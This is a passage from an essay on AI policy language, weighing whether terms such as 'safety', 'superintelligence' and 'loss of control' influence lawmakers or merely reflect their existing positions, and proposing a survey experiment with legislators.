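Salvaggio concludes that "definitions structure policy". Countries that can't do their own AI research may rely on the panel's report, and a ministry that copies its definition will repeat the omission. Salvaggio also contrasts the panel with the UN's climate panel, which attributes global warming to human activity year after year.

The omission is real, but its effect on policy is doubtful. A definition of AI determines which systems a rule covers, and other clauses determine who must obey it. The EU AI Act doesn't say that people define a system's objectives, yet it imposes duties on the companies that develop and deploy AI. The UN report, in a line Salvaggio quotes with approval, attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". The climate comparison shows that naming the people responsible isn't enough to produce agreement on policy, since governments have accepted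 for decades that humans are warming the planet and have still disagreed about what to do.

Salvaggio wrote two weeks after the report came out, too early for any law to show the report's influence. Salvaggio describes how wording might lead officials to overlook developers, as critics say "rogue" does, but gives no example of this happening.

### Whether words lead policy or follow it

Keller (2024), in *Beyond the Buzz*, worries about vocabulary that comes from companies. "Artificial general intelligence", for example, means AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. Companies have made it a business milestone, although there is no agreed way to tell when they have reached it. Legislators without time to check may adopt the industry's confidence along with its term. Keller mentions the US Senate's closed meetings on AI in the fall of 2023, where industry figures were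 especially prominent. But those figures also brought arguments and expertise, so if senators left agreeing with them, the terminology need not be the reason.

Alternatively, officials may choose words to suit positions they already hold. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, describes people in AI policy strategically promoting economic, geopolitical and ethical framings to influence policymakers, which implies that they decided what they wanted before choosing a framing. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, also found that American policy discussions paid a lot of attention to AI's social and ethical side, but that this attention was partly superficial and secondary to economic and geopolitical aims. Ethical language was evidently not enough to change those priorities.

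The renamed institutes better fit the alternative, that policy views determine the choice of words. In both countries a new government inherited an institute with "safety" in its name from political opponents and dropped the word within eight months. The inherited word didn't commit either government to its predecessor's priorities. Lutnick's objection to regulation was an opinion about policy, and the name followed from it. Trump's case is clearer. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he announced the new term while backing industry self-regulation. If the dread many people attach to "superintelligence" drove policy, he should have become more cautious. But he may not feel that dread, and this is only one case.

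The British government's 2023 paper is the opposite kind of counterexample to Salvaggio's argument. Its foreword called AI "a product of human creation that we have the power to shape and direct", which is the emphasis Salvaggio finds lacking in the UN report, yet the paper also said that the AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator.

Still, people who choose a word for a purpose usually expect it to affect somebody. Kyle's mention of public expectations suggests that he had an audience in mind. Even a name that only expresses a minister's existing view could change which scientists apply to work at the institute, or how willingly a legislature funds it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Separating the effect of the name from that of the remit would also be hard, because a researcher who doesn't propose a study of bias may be following the remit rather than responding to the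 name.

Words most surely influence policy when they are in a statute. If a court has to decide what "loss of control" means in California's SB 53, companies will have to follow its interpretation whether or not the phrase frightens anyone. This influence comes from the phrase's descriptive meaning, so it is not evidence that officials respond to emotive meaning.

Researchers could test that idea directly by sending legislators the same briefing on an AI bill, with "loss of control" in half the copies and a plain paraphrase in the rest, and asking whether they support the bill. Recruiting enough legislators would be difficult. A survey the size of Hatz's second wave, split in two, could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 percentage points or more. If a third of the 7,300 state legislators answered, it could detect gaps of about six points, but legislators are busy and a response that high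 is unlikely. Their staff would be worth testing separately, since an aide often writes the briefing in which a legislator first reads the phrase.
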